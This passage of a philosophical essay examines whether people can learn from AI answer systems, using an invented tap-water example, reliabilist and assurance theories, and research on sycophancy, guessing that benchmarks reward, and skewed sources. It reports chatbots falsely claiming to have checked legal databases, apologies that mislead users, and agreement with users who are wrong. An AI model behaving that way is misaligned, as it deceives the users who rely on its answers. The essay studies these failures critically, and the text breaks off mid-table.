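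Treating the chatbot as someone's proxy also leaves the problem of who is responsible. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that responsibility for what a chatbot says appears to belong to the chatbot itself. This means that either these machines don't really speak, or we need to broaden our notion of responsibility to include them. Broadening the notion wouldn't give users the assurance Moran has in mind, because merely calling the chatbot responsible for the "Yes" wouldn't give the resident a better reason to believe it.

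Whoever wrote a page the system cites is a more promising source of assurance. The utility published a report on its water, and people there presumably stand behind the figure of 11 districts out of 13. A resident who follows a link to the report can rely on their word. But the utility's assurance covers only what it said. It never told anyone that the water in this district met the standard, so its assurance can't cover the system's reply.

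### The user as eavesdropper

The last option is to accept that the system assures nobody but deny that this matters much. Earl learned about the affair even though Ben was not speaking to him, so perhaps users can learn from answers that give them no assurance.

The comparison with Earl isn't exact, because Ben assured Kate, while the AI system assures nobody. People assured each other of many things in the texts that the model learned from, but the reply about the water isn't one of those assurances. On Moran's account, then, the user has less to rely on than Earl, since nobody has a right of complaint that she can count on. She is closer to the person who overhears an exam answer. If Schmitt is right about that case, she can still have a reason to believe the answer, and the strength of that reason depends on how reliably the system answers questions like hers.

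Hinchman could agree with much of this. Someone who merely hears an assertion can be warranted in believing it by reasoning from evidence that its source is trustworthy. A user can treat an answer system as a truth-gauge without slighting anyone, though treating a person that way may slight them.

This solution works, but it requires more of users than trusting a speaker would. Maitra and Nolan describe an old barometer from a garage sale that happens to work perfectly. A buyer who believes its reading without checking the barometer doesn't know the air pressure, even though the reading is correct. For the same reason, a user needs some evidence that the answer system is reliable, and evidence of its reliability on other subjects may not be enough.

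### What the resident is left with

On the assurance view, nobody told the resident that the water was safe. Like someone relying on Brandom's parrot, the resident would have to defend the belief alone, with whatever evidence there was that the system is reliable.

A careless clerk at the utility might glance at the headline of the press release and tell the resident, "Yes, your water meets the lead standard." The clerk would have assured the resident without taking proper care, so on Moran's account the resident would have only a bad reason to believe it. On Hinchman's account the resident would have no warrant at all if the clerk is untrustworthy on the subject. The same holds for the second resident, whose district passed, since the clerk would have said "Yes" to anyone. Replacing the system with this clerk would therefore do little to support either resident's belief, though it would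 give the first resident someone to complain to.

A careful clerk would ask for the resident's address, look up the district and say that it had failed. The resident would get both the checking and the clerk's willingness to take responsibility for the result. An answer system could do the same checking without that willingness, and the resident would at least avoid drinking the water.

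## Reliabilist views and what they imply for AI answers

If an answer system looks up the district's figures and reports them correctly, a reliabilist will say that the resident can learn from it, whether or not anyone takes responsibility for the reply. Reliabilists judge the reply by how often answers produced in that way are true. Of the main theories of testimony, this is the most favourable to AI systems. But it makes the status of the resident's belief depend on a success rate, and it is hard to say which success rate is relevant.

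### Process reliabilism

Alvin Goldman set out process reliabilism in the 1970s. Elizabeth Fricker's *Unreliable Testimony* calls reliabilism the dominant theory in current analytic epistemology. In its simplest form, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, such as seeing a nearby object in daylight, but not wishful thinking. The believer doesn't have to know how the process works, or even that it is reliable.

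Vallor and Wu (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, suggest that people already take a reliabilist view of machine learning without realising it. This would account for so many organisations adopting systems whose workings nobody can explain. As the title indicates, they don't think reliabilism is enough.

### Speakers who don't believe what they say

A traditional view holds that speakers can pass on only the knowledge they have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, part of the view's appeal comes from a comparison with memory, because a person can't know something by remembering it if they never knew it before. In *Learning from Words* (2008), Lackey argues against this view using a series of invented speakers.

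Stella is a creationist who teaches biology. She has read the textbooks and tells her class that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, but she doesn't believe it, so she doesn't know it. Her pupils believe her and seem to end up knowing it.

Bertha is a stranger case. Faulkner (2009), in a review of *Learning from Words*, describes her as having a brain lesion that shifts her beliefs about animals one place along a list. If "deer" comes just before "horse" on the list, she sees a deer and believes it is a horse. Surgery then gives her a second fault, which shifts what she says one place back, so she means to say something false but says "deer". Bertha is a consistent liar with consistently false beliefs, yet what she says about animals is always right.

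Lackey concludes that we learn from what speakers say, not from what they believe. A speaker must reliably make true statements, whether or not she believes them. Lackey's view is a hybrid because the hearer also needs reasons to accept what the speaker says, and neither requirement is enough alone. In another of her cases, Fred has good reasons to trust Helen, who tells him that Pauline knows about birds. Pauline doesn't, so although it was sensible of Fred to listen to her, he can't learn about albatrosses from her.

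Faulkner thinks these cases prove less than Lackey supposes. Stella passes on what biologists know, so the traditional view needs only a small change to require knowledge from someone in the chain, not necessarily the last speaker. Bertha's hearers can learn from her, but only as they would from a thermometer, by relying on her record. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* report that Lackey and others have responded to this change with cases in which the first person in the chain also lacks the knowledge.

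The repaired view has an odd consequence for the second resident, whose district passed the lead test. The utility's staff, at the start of the chain, knew that the district had passed. But the system based its "Yes" on a headline about the whole city, so the answer didn't come from their knowledge.

### From Bertha to a machine

If people can learn from a speaker whose beliefs are false, it is hard to see why they couldn't learn from one who has no beliefs. Lackey reserves testimony for persons, but nothing in the cases of Stella and Bertha supports that restriction, because their beliefs don't help explain why their hearers end up with the truth.

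Some philosophers object to an earlier step. Fricker has argued that testimonial knowledge requires a speaker who knows what they say, not just one who is reliable. *Reliability and knowledge in the epistemology of testimony* disputes this. If Fricker is right, neither Bertha nor a machine without beliefs can give us testimonial knowledge.

Wheeler starts from reliabilism and asks what distinguishes a testifier from an instrument. Both can produce true beliefs reliably, so reliability can't be the difference. Wheeler answers that only testifiers can deceive. Since engineers can design some robots to deceive, those robots can testify.

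This test is clear, but it may not be the right one. In Green's telescope example, we would say that the person who stuck on the fake picture did the deceiving. Someone who sees a robot as an instrument could likewise say that its designer does the deceiving. Wheeler's argument is more convincing for a machine that chooses for itself when to mislead. Even then, passing Wheeler's test gives the resident no extra reason to believe the "Yes", because the capacity to deceive makes a source more dangerous without making it more accurate.

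Lackey's requirement on hearers also limits how far her view can justify believing AI answers. DuVall (2026), in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, applies reductionism, anti-reductionism and Lackey's combined view to language models and concludes that a belief based solely on a model's say-so is unjustified on all three. DuVall allows that a model can be a credible expert under the right conditions. Someone who has established that those conditions hold has done some checking before believing the answer.

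### Can a source pass on knowledge it lacks?

The principle that Stella seems to break has a more general form. Baggio, in *Counter-closure principles in the age of complex software systems* (2025), states the version for testimony roughly as follows:

> If a hearer believes that *p* solely on the basis of a speaker's testimony, and the hearer knows that *p*, then the speaker knows that *p*.

The name comes from the study of inference, where closure principles describe how knowledge passes from premises to conclusions. A counter-closure principle goes from conclusion back to premise, so anyone who knows a conclusion solely by inferring it from a premise must also know the premise.

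Baggio first argues that the principle fails for inference. You look at an expensive watch, read 2:58 and conclude that you aren't late for a meeting at seven. It is actually 2:57, so your premise is false, yet you know the conclusion. In a contrasting case, you see your classmate Nogot driving a Ford and conclude that somebody in the class owns one. Nogot doesn't, but Havit does, and you know nothing about Havit's car. Your conclusion is true, but you don't know it.

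Baggio explains the difference by asking what you could still reason from after learning of the error. If you learned that the watch was slightly off, you could still use "it is about 2:58", but if you learned that the Ford wasn't Nogot's, you would have nothing to reason from. The second resident's belief about the water seems closer to the Ford case. The headline suggests that the whole city met the standard, which is false. The nearest truth is that 11 of 13 districts did, and that doesn't settle whether the resident's district is among them.

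In discussing testimony, Baggio pairs Stella's case with one about an imagined medical system, HealthBot-X. Tom has had muscle weakness and episodes of paralysis for five years. The system has no beliefs, but it suggests a rare condition, stiff-person syndrome, and an antibody test for it. Tom's doctors review its reasoning and confirm the diagnosis. Baggio argues that the roles in this exchange match those in Stella's classroom, so anyone who thinks Stella's pupils learned something from her should also think the doctors learned something from HealthBot-X.

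The example is less clear-cut than Stella's, because the doctors eventually relied on an antibody test. Baggio replies that they already had some understanding from the system before the test, and that they probably wouldn't have ordered one without the system. But a suggestion can be worth testing without giving anyone knowledge, since an unreliable source could have suggested the same test by luck. Baggio's comparison with a lab technician is better. If the technician distrusts conventional medicine but interprets the data reliably, few people would deny that doctors can learn from the technician's report.

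AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, bears on Faulkner's repair. It predicted structures that biologists had not worked out, so it was not passing on what someone already knew. But AlphaFold is more like an instrument than a speaker, so it is clearer evidence that people can get new knowledge from a system without beliefs than that they can get it by testimony.

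Baggio also answers the objection that machines can't testify because nobody can hold them to norms. We can evaluate a heart without blaming it, by asking whether it pumped blood, whether it worked in the normal way, and whether it does so consistently. We can evaluate an answer system similarly. In the water example, the questions have different answers because the parts worked as designed but the reply was false.

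### Which process to measure

To decide whether the resident's belief is justified, a reliabilist has to say which process produced it. The same event can be described as "reading an AI answer", "reading this system's answers about public notices", or "reading this system's answers about which districts failed a test", and each process may have a different success rate. Philosophers call this the generality problem, after a 1998 paper by Earl Conee and Richard Feldman.

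An invented set of 1,000 answers makes the difficulty concrete. Suppose 900 of them answer common questions and 100 answer rare ones.

| Answers | Number | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| To common questions | 900 | 864 | 96% |
| To rare questions | 100 | 56 | 56% |
| All | 1,000 | 920 | 92% |

The overall figure is an average weighted by how often people ask each kind of question:

$$0.9 \times 0.96 + 0.1 \times 0.56 = 0.92$$

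A company could truthfully advertise 92% accuracy even if its system answered only 56% of rare questions correctly. Rare questions make up a tenth of the total but account for 44 of the 80 errors. The company could raise its overall score without improving a single answer by attracting more people with common questions.

Now suppose the system marks 50 of its rare answers as doubtful, and 36 of those are wrong. Of the 50 rare answers it leaves unmarked, 42 (84%) are right. The answers themselves are the same as before. Users will now hesitate over 14 correct answers, but they can pick out most of the wrong rare answers. Accuracy across all unmarked answers rises much less, from 92% to about 95%, so anyone looking only at that figure would miss most of the benefit.

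Without the marks, all 100 rare answers are written in the same fluent prose. Users who can't tell that their question is rare can't know that the 92% doesn't apply to them. The resident was probably in this position, because "Does my tap water meet the standard?" sounds like a common question, and in most cities the headline would have been correct.

*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (August 2026) proposes choosing among descriptions of a process by looking at where the system gets its information and what can check it, before looking at the results. A system that retrieves medical guidelines may do well on questions those guidelines answer, but calling it "reliable on medical questions" invites people to trust it about a patient whose blood pressure nobody has taken. The paper acknowledges that a careful reliabilist could reach the same verdict by describing the process more narrowly.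 Its contribution would be a principled reason for choosing the narrower description, provided the proposal predicts where systems will fail.

### Why users can't easily tell

People rarely have accuracy data for the sources they use, so they judge reliability by other signs. Magnus examines five of these and argues that chatbots interfere with each.

The simplest of these is authority. Magnus argues that a chatbot can't have it, because a chatbot models what people say and not the things they are talking about. In 2023 two American lawyers cited court cases that ChatGPT had invented. When one of them asked whether the cases were real, ChatGPT replied that it had checked legal databases, which it had no means of doing. This part of the argument is weaker now that systems can search, open pages and run code. An answer that links to the utility's report can draw on the report's authority, but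 only as far as the report supports the answer, and the resident would have to open the link to check.

Style is a useful sign of knowledge among people because those who have learned to talk like physicists have usually learned some physics too. Language models learned to produce expert prose directly, so their prose is much weaker evidence of knowledge.

Readers can also ask whether a claim is plausible. Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, and it credited the thesis to William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. A reader can see that two of the names are wrong without knowing what the thesis is. But this check works only for rejecting bad answers. When a person says something plausible, the hearer can usually tell whether it is a firm claim or a guess, and Magnus thinks a chatbot's tone doesn't indicate which it is.

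The fourth method is to test a source on what you already know. If it gets those things right, it would be a coincidence for its knowledge to end exactly where yours does. That coincidence is less surprising with chatbots. ChatGPT gave Magnus good answers about a well-known argument but bad ones about the thesis, which is closely related but appears in only a handful of papers. In the invented figures above, a user who tested the system on 20 common questions would probably see 19 right answers and learn nothing about its accuracy on rare questions.

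Finally, people can consult several sources. Asking the same chatbot again, or a similar one, adds little, since the answers may share the same faults. Consulting traditional sources as well is safer, but Magnus wonders why anyone would then bother with the chatbot. One answer is that a chatbot can find the traditional source quickly, which is a good reason to use it but not yet a reason to believe what it says.

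Magnus also doubts that a single truth-ratio for chatbots makes sense. Results differ among products, subjects and wordings, and companies change their models between conversations. If a chatbot stops giving a notorious wrong answer, its developers may have improved it generally or fixed only that answer. Measurement can still be useful, but a figure needs a date and a description of the questions.

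### What measurements have found

*News Integrity in AI Assistants*, published by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC in October 2025, is one of the largest tests of AI answers about news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers, in 14 languages, from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They assessed accuracy, sourcing, context and whether the answer separated opinion from fact. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing citations or citations that didn't support the claim, were the most common and appeared in 31%. Major accuracy problems appeared in 20%.

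The gap between 45% and 20% shows that the error rate depends on what counts as "wrong". An answer can be true and still cite a page that doesn't support it. For a reliabilist, that answer isn't necessarily a bad basis for belief, but the reader can't use the citation to check it. The journalists also asked only about news, where facts change quickly, and they tested products that the companies have since replaced. These percentages are therefore not a reliable estimate of a current system's error rate.

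OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short, deliberately hard factual questions. The comparison closely resembles the calculation about doubtful answers. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined 52%.

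The older model does slightly better on the usual score, the share of questions answered correctly. But about 46% of the answers the newer model actually gave were right, compared with about 24% of the older model's. A user who believed every answer would have acquired almost three times as many false beliefs from the older model. Both models have successors, and neither was accurate enough to rely on, but the comparison still shows that ranking models by correct answers alone can place a worse testifier above a better one.

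### Reliable by luck

Bertha is reliable only because her two faults cancel out. Suppose a surgeon cures her eyesight and leaves her speech alone. She now has true beliefs about animals, but everything she says about them is false. Her hearers know her excellent record and have no warning that she is no longer reliable.

Many people worry about simple reliabilism because a process can have a high success rate for reasons that have little to do with the truth of what it produces, and that rate lasts only while conditions stay the same. Something similar could happen to an answer system. If raters like confident answers, and most confident answers on some subject happen to be true, training on their preferences will produce a good record on that subject. The system is likely to fail where confident answers are not usually true.

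*Grounding Without Corrective Control* tries to identify what is missing in such cases. It compares two sources of the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead": a laboratory that checks its instruments against known standards, and a language model that writes the sentence because numbers like this are common in such reports. Both sentences may be true, but only the laboratory's would have changed if the amount of lead had been different.

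The paper calls an output *answerable* when a mismatch with the facts can affect whether the system produces it, keeps it or withdraws it. Models inherit some answerability from their training text, because scientists and editors corrected much of that text against the facts. They can gain more from training against a proof checker or a set of software tests. But once training ends, new mismatches can't affect the model this way. For example, a model that became good at arithmetic by training against a checker still can't detect whether today's figure is right.

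*Corrective control* is more demanding. A system has it only if it can detect and repair new mistakes, which takes five things:

1. Information about the relevant fact reaches the system.
2. The system can register a mismatch.
3. The check doesn't simply repeat the error it is meant to catch.
4. The mismatch is specific enough to show what needs changing.
5. The system can make the change in time.

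The chain fails if any one of these conditions is missing. If an independent monitor correctly reports when a thermometer's readings drift, but everyone ignores the reports, the first four conditions hold and nothing improves. In the water example, the facts about the 13 districts reached the system in the text of the press release, but nothing compared the displayed "Yes" with that text, so the chain failed at the second step.

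The third condition also matters for the system that marks its doubtful answers. If the same model writes and judges the answers, it may be confident about the things it gets wrong. The relevant figures are how often the checker repeats the error when an answer is wrong and how often it objects to right answers. In the invented example, the system marked as doubtful 36 of the 44 wrong answers to rare questions and 14 of the 56 right ones.

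The paper distinguishes a system's reliability from its capacity to be corrected, because a system can have one without the other. A nearly perfect system may seldom need correcting and have no means of being corrected, and a poor one may correct itself constantly. A critic might object that the capacity to be corrected is only reliability measured under a wider range of conditions. The objection has some force, since a process that works only while nothing changes has a poor success rate once changes count. The paper proposes to test its framework by giving systems either retrieval or a measuring tool and asking questions that need one or the other. If retrieval alone helped equally with both kinds of question, the result would count heavily against the framework. So far the paper has tried its method of analysis only on simulated data, so its claim to predict failures better than simpler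 accounts is untested.

### The hearer who feels wronged

Two neighbours could each be right about local matters 92% of the time, with one making honest mistakes in the remaining cases and the other lying. A reliabilist who looks only at the rates has to count them as equally good sources, yet someone who finds out about the lies will feel wronged in a way that honest mistakes wouldn't justify.

This difference partly shows up in the rates. A liar's false statements are probably concentrated where the liar has something to gain, so anyone buying the liar's car should expect what the liar says about it to be true much less than 92% of the time. Rare questions pose the same problem, and the same narrower measurement helps here too.

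Lies would wrong the hearer even if they were scattered at random. Defenders of the assurance view treat the hearer's right to complain as support for their view. Reliabilists can reply that what makes a belief justified is a separate matter from what makes a lie wrong. Stella's pupils may feel cheated when they learn that she never believed her lessons, but they don't lose their knowledge of evolution as a result.

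That reply seems right, but it means reliabilism can't address the complaint itself. Reliabilism can explain why the "Yes" was a poor basis for the resident's belief, just as it can explain why a stopped clock is a poor basis for a belief about the time. But whether anybody owed the resident a better answer depends on facts about people and organisations, which accuracy rates don't include.

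## How answers can mislead systematically without anyone intending it

Accuracy rates also don't show which way the errors go. Imagine two systems that answer the question about lead for residents of all 13 districts, with equal numbers asking in each. One, Headline, relies on the heading of the press release and always answers "Yes". It is wrong for everyone in the two failing districts and for nobody else. The other, Lookup, finds the right district but gets two in every 13 answers wrong at random. Both are right about 85% of the time. A resident of a failing district who asks three times and goes with the majority will get the wrong answer about 6% of the time from Lookup, but every time from Headline.

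Headline's errors are a case of structural distortion, like the false reply in the water example. They all lean the same way because of how the system's parts and incentives fit together. We can explain them by describing the parts and what their makers rewarded, without supposing that anyone wished to deceive. Lookup's errors are random, with no consistent direction. A lie does have a direction, but it comes from a speaker who wants someone to believe something the speaker thinks is false.

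An accurate answer can mislead. If Headline had replied "The utility's press release says the water meets the lead standard", the answer would have been accurate, but the resident would still have come away with a false belief about the tap.

Structural distortions include factual errors and systematic omissions in answers. They also include biases in the text a model learned from and slants that later training or prompts add, either of which can cause those errors and omissions. An omission can also lead to an error, as when the water reply was false because the display had omitted something.

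### The charge of bullshit

Many critics think chatbots mislead because they have no concern for truth. As Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) note in *Chatbot apologies*, people often call chatbot output "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. A bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true, unlike a liar, who keeps track of the truth in order to lead people away from it. Springer Nature Communities' *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* summarises a 2024 paper by Hicks, Humphries and Slater, who distinguish "soft" bullshit, which is indifference to truth, from "hard" bullshit, which adds an intent to deceive. They think ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind.

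Magnus and his co-authors make the same charge about apologies. When a user said that a wrong answer had cost them $130, Microsoft's Copilot replied that it was sorry and wanted to help make things right. A person who said this seriously would be promising not to repeat the mistake. If the chatbot retains nothing from the conversation, its apology misleads too, because the user may think someone has noted the error.

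*When the Wrong AI Gets Called "Bullshit"*, on Springer Nature Communities, presents an article objecting that Frankfurt's concept of bullshit applies only to agents who could care about truth, and that language models aren't such agents. Defenders of the charge can fall back on the weaker charge of "soft bullshit" and say only that nothing in the process tracks truth.

Even then, the charge of indifference doesn't describe structural distortion. An indifferent speaker might make errors in every direction, and a system can distort even if its parts track the truth. In the water example, the language model's draft included the qualification about the districts, so blaming the false "Yes" on the model's indifference would fault the component that got the answer right.

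### Training that rewards agreement

Sycophancy is the distortion researchers have studied most. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) defines it as *inappropriate* agreement, since there is nothing wrong with agreeing with a user who is right.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how it can grow during training. Raters compare pairs of replies, and developers fit a reward model to their choices. If raters lean even slightly toward replies that agree with the user, the reward model learns to score agreement higher. Further training then shifts the language model toward high-scoring replies. In the ideal case, the result is

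$$P_{\text{after}}(y \mid x) \propto P_{\text{before}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here *x* is the user's message, *y* is a reply, *r* is the reply's score, and β measures how strongly training favors high scores. Suppose a model agrees with a mistaken user 30% of the time, and every agreeing reply scores one point more than every correction. Training with β = 1 raises that rate to 54%, and training with β = 2 raises it to 76%. If corrections scored higher, the same training would make agreement rarer. A model that almost never agreed with mistaken users before training would change little.

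Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above correction. They took factual questions, added a user's wrong suggestion or challenge, and generated 64 replies to each prompt that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. As the theory predicts, picking the highest-scoring reply from a larger batch increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the others.

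Raters who reward agreement for good reasons may still teach a model to agree more generally. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta examined three collections of human ratings. For each, they took the share of cases in which raters preferred the more agreeable of two replies and subtracted the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and only 1.5 in the third. It was often largest where the user was right, so a liking for flattery is too simple an explanation.

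Automated graders can add to the problem. The Meta researchers asked a Claude model to write marking schemes for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The scheme for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small Llama model trained on schemes that emphasised such values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% when the schemes emphasised the opposite values. The researchers had chosen 20 values likely to have this effect, and 20 random values had effects in both directions. The experiment therefore gives little idea of how large the effect is in commercial products, but it does show that training a model to be kind can also make it somewhat more flattering.

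Remembering users can also make an answer system more likely to agree with them when it shouldn't. Across 14 models, placing a short profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference.

Evidence on whether sycophancy has shrunk is mixed:

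- *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared models by release date and found no significant trend since 2024.
- *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that the average score of Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in generation 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in generation 3.0.
- *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) found that more capable models were less sycophantic, with rates of 12% for GPT models and 40% for Mistral's.

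Longer conversations remain difficult even for recent models. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user put pressure on eight models over five exchanges. Failure rates ran from 26% for Grok 4.6 to 64% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A single-question test would have missed the 94% of failures that came after the first reply. Everyday failure rates are probably lower, because the researchers chose hard scenarios.

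### Tests that reward guessing

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues describe asking three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for and getting three different wrong answers. Although the answers differed, each chatbot misled in the same way, by presenting its guess as knowledge.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" starts its explanation with pretraining. A model can learn spelling from recurring patterns, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern. The paper proves, in a simplified setting, that the share of such facts a pretrained model gets wrong should be at least about the share that appears exactly once in its training text, even if that text contains no errors.

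Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most popular tests give an "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −*L* for a wrong answer. A model whose answer has probability *p* of being right gains by answering when

$$p - L(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

If a test has no penalty for wrong answers, any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. With a penalty of 1, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with a penalty of 3, the threshold is 75%. Developers use test scores to choose models and training methods, so they can select for guessing when they mean to select for knowledge.

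Kalai and colleagues tried a simple remedy on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered 4,326 factual questions twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they didn't. All four models gave fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the remedy. The researchers propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can hold back unless guessing is harmless.

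This incentive still favors true answers, since the best guess is the most likely answer, but it removes any reason for a model to distinguish guesses from knowledge.

The best models now guess considerably less. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a test that rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. Scores range from −100 to 100. Only four of 40 models scored above zero on the first version, and the best scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, even though the company has removed questions that had become too easy. Another model, Gemini 4 Argon, gives a wrong answer to only 4% of the questions it doesn't get right, and mostly declines or answers partially instead.

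### Sources that reach the model

Even a model that never guesses can mislead if its sources are unrepresentative. *Invisible Source Skew* (Klonick and DiResta, 2026) describes how paywalls, limits on automated visitors, licensing deals and product decisions determine which pages an answer system uses. Each decision may be sensible on its own, but together they can change what millions of people read.

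According to Promptwatch, a company that tracks AI citations, the discussion site Reddit supplied 3.83% of the citations in ChatGPT's search answers from mid-July to early August 2026. Its share began to fall on August 8, the day ChatGPT changed how it splits questions into searches, and averaged 0.52% from August 14 to 17. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the change caused the fall. Some analysts attributed an earlier drop, in 2025, to Google, which had stopped letting automated tools fetch 100 search results at once. If they were right, a technical change at Google reduced how often OpenAI's product cited Reddit.

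These figures don't show that the answers got worse. Losing forum posts may improve an answer about a drug dose but weaken one about repairing a dishwasher. But a reader can't tell from the answer that a whole class of sources is gone.

Sources can also become outdated without disappearing. When Klonick and DiResta wrote about Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI, in August 2026, it appeared not to have updated any article since April 24. More than 13,000 suggested corrections were waiting, and other AI products were still citing its pages.

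Training text can be just as unrepresentative. In August 2026, Google won a bankruptcy auction for internal records of the failed Spirit Airlines, including about 100 million emails. The sale was subject to final approval. Because healthy companies rarely sell their email, a model trained on such records could learn about business disproportionately from companies that failed, even if every email is genuine. Klonick and DiResta don't claim to know how Google would use the data.

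### Facts about the wrong person or firm

True statements can also combine into a false one. In *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*, Forrester (2026) calls this "entity conflation".

Suppose two unrelated firms are called Northgate Roofing, one in Leeds and one in Bristol, and a court has fined the Leeds firm over safety. A customer in Bristol asks whether Northgate Roofing is reliable. The retriever matches the name and returns passages about both firms. The passage about the fine comes from the middle of a news story that mentioned Leeds only in its opening line, so nothing in the model's input shows which firm the court fined. The model writes a fluent paragraph that combines the Bristol firm's address with the Leeds firm's fine.

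Errors like this probably affect some subjects more than others. If most pages that mention the name are about the Leeds firm, an answer system is more likely to attribute the Leeds firm's history to the lesser-known Bristol firm than the reverse. A private person who shares a name with a notorious criminal faces the same risk. Checking each fact against its source won't reveal the error unless the checker also confirms which firm or person the source is about.

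### Pages written for answer systems to repeat

Publishers adapt to whatever answer systems cite. Klonick and DiResta note that brands and creators work to get their content into AI answers, although they have little information about why one source rises and another falls. They have some clues, such as Chen and Koudas's finding that titles matching users' questions have an advantage.

Suppose the water utility's press office learns this and changes the heading of its release to "Does your tap water meet the lead standard? Yes". The release gets more citations, so the office writes the next one the same way, and other utilities copy the format. The pages that reach the model now open with short, reassuring answers and put the exceptions later, although nobody has added a false figure to any report.

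If the press office chose the heading to hide the two failing districts, it is deceiving people and the answer system is passing the deception on. If the office only wanted more readers, the distortion is structural. The resident gets the same reply in both cases, so they can't tell from the reply alone whether the office meant to deceive.

The same technique can also improve answers. The utility could publish a page for each district, with the address range and test result in the title, and the retriever would probably find the right one. But this takes effort, and organisations with something to sell or defend have more reason to make that effort than others.

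### Why checking each part misses the problem

The water system's engineers could have tested every part and found nothing wrong. They would check the top page against the question, the model's draft against that page, and the displayed words against the draft's opening. But none of these tests would check the displayed words against what the utility found in the resident's district.

Testers could make that comparison by testing the whole system, but only if they tried an address in a failing district. If they tried five addresses from randomly chosen districts, they would have a 43% chance of missing both failing districts and seeing only correct answers.

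Developers also often judge the quality of ratings by how much the raters agree with each other. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who work under the same conditions may share a bias, which their agreement would hide.

Testing a model apart from the product people use can also mislead. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) asked models from four companies to evaluate ethnonationalist pseudo-science, using both the public websites and the programming interface (API) on four dates between October 2025 and February 2026. They concluded that a model's stance depends on its hidden instructions, safety filters, routing and unannounced updates. A researcher who tests only the API may therefore learn little about what the public reads.

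### Distortions that companies know about

Companies know about many of these faults. OpenAI says that hallucinations aren't inevitable, because a model can decline to answer when it is uncertain. Meta's researchers measured the effect of user profiles. One could reasonably object that a distortion is no longer unintended once a company knows about it and leaves it in place.

The usual reply is that people foresee many things they don't intend. A dentist knows that drilling will hurt but doesn't drill in order to hurt the patient, and would gladly use a painless method that worked as well. To judge whether a company intends a distortion in its system's answers, we can ask whether it would lose something it wanted if the distortion disappeared and nothing else changed.

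It isn't always obvious whether flattery is unintended. When Pulipaka and colleagues instructed GPT-6 Astra to put accuracy first, its sycophancy failures fell from 27.4% to 3.1%. But it also ignored or misread what users had shared in 15.5% of conversations designed to test warmth, up from 0.9%. A company that keeps the default might be choosing to accept some flattery for the sake of warmth.

That defence is weaker if the company could have both. A different instruction, which also asked for warmth, cut GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy to 8.2% without making it colder. The researchers tuned this instruction to their own test, so it may work less well elsewhere. Still, a company that knew of such a remedy and didn't bother to try it would be careless, even if it didn't mean to mislead anyone.

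The objection is correct, however, if a company keeps the flattery because the false belief that their work is excellent brings users back. The false belief is then part of how the company makes money. A distortion can therefore begin by accident and become intended without any change in the answers. To tell whether it is intended, we have to know why the company kept it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model sycophantic, which suggests that the company didn't want that much flattery.

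In the water example, the engineers didn't know that the display was cutting off important qualifications. Suppose the resident complains, but the engineers keep the length limit because longer replies look untidy on a phone. They still don't want the next resident to believe anything false about lead, but they can no longer call the error an accident.

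## Whether the company behind the system is the testifier

The engineers who keep the length limit work for a company. Perhaps that company used the answer system to tell the resident that the water met the standard, even if nothing in the system meant to tell the resident anything. The argument that answer systems can't testify doesn't rule this out, because the company isn't one of the system's components.

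Organisations often make statements, as when a bank reports its profits or a police force denies a charge of brutality. How they do this is less obvious, since an organisation has no voice of its own and may have no mind.

### How a group can say what no member believes

One might think that a group says something when enough of its members say it. Ludwig, in *Proxy Assertion*, describes a chess club for which this fails. The club will meet at the library on Friday nights if three conditions hold, and its members vote on each condition separately. They divide into three equal camps:

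| Condition | Camp A | Camp B | Camp C | Club |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The library is central | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
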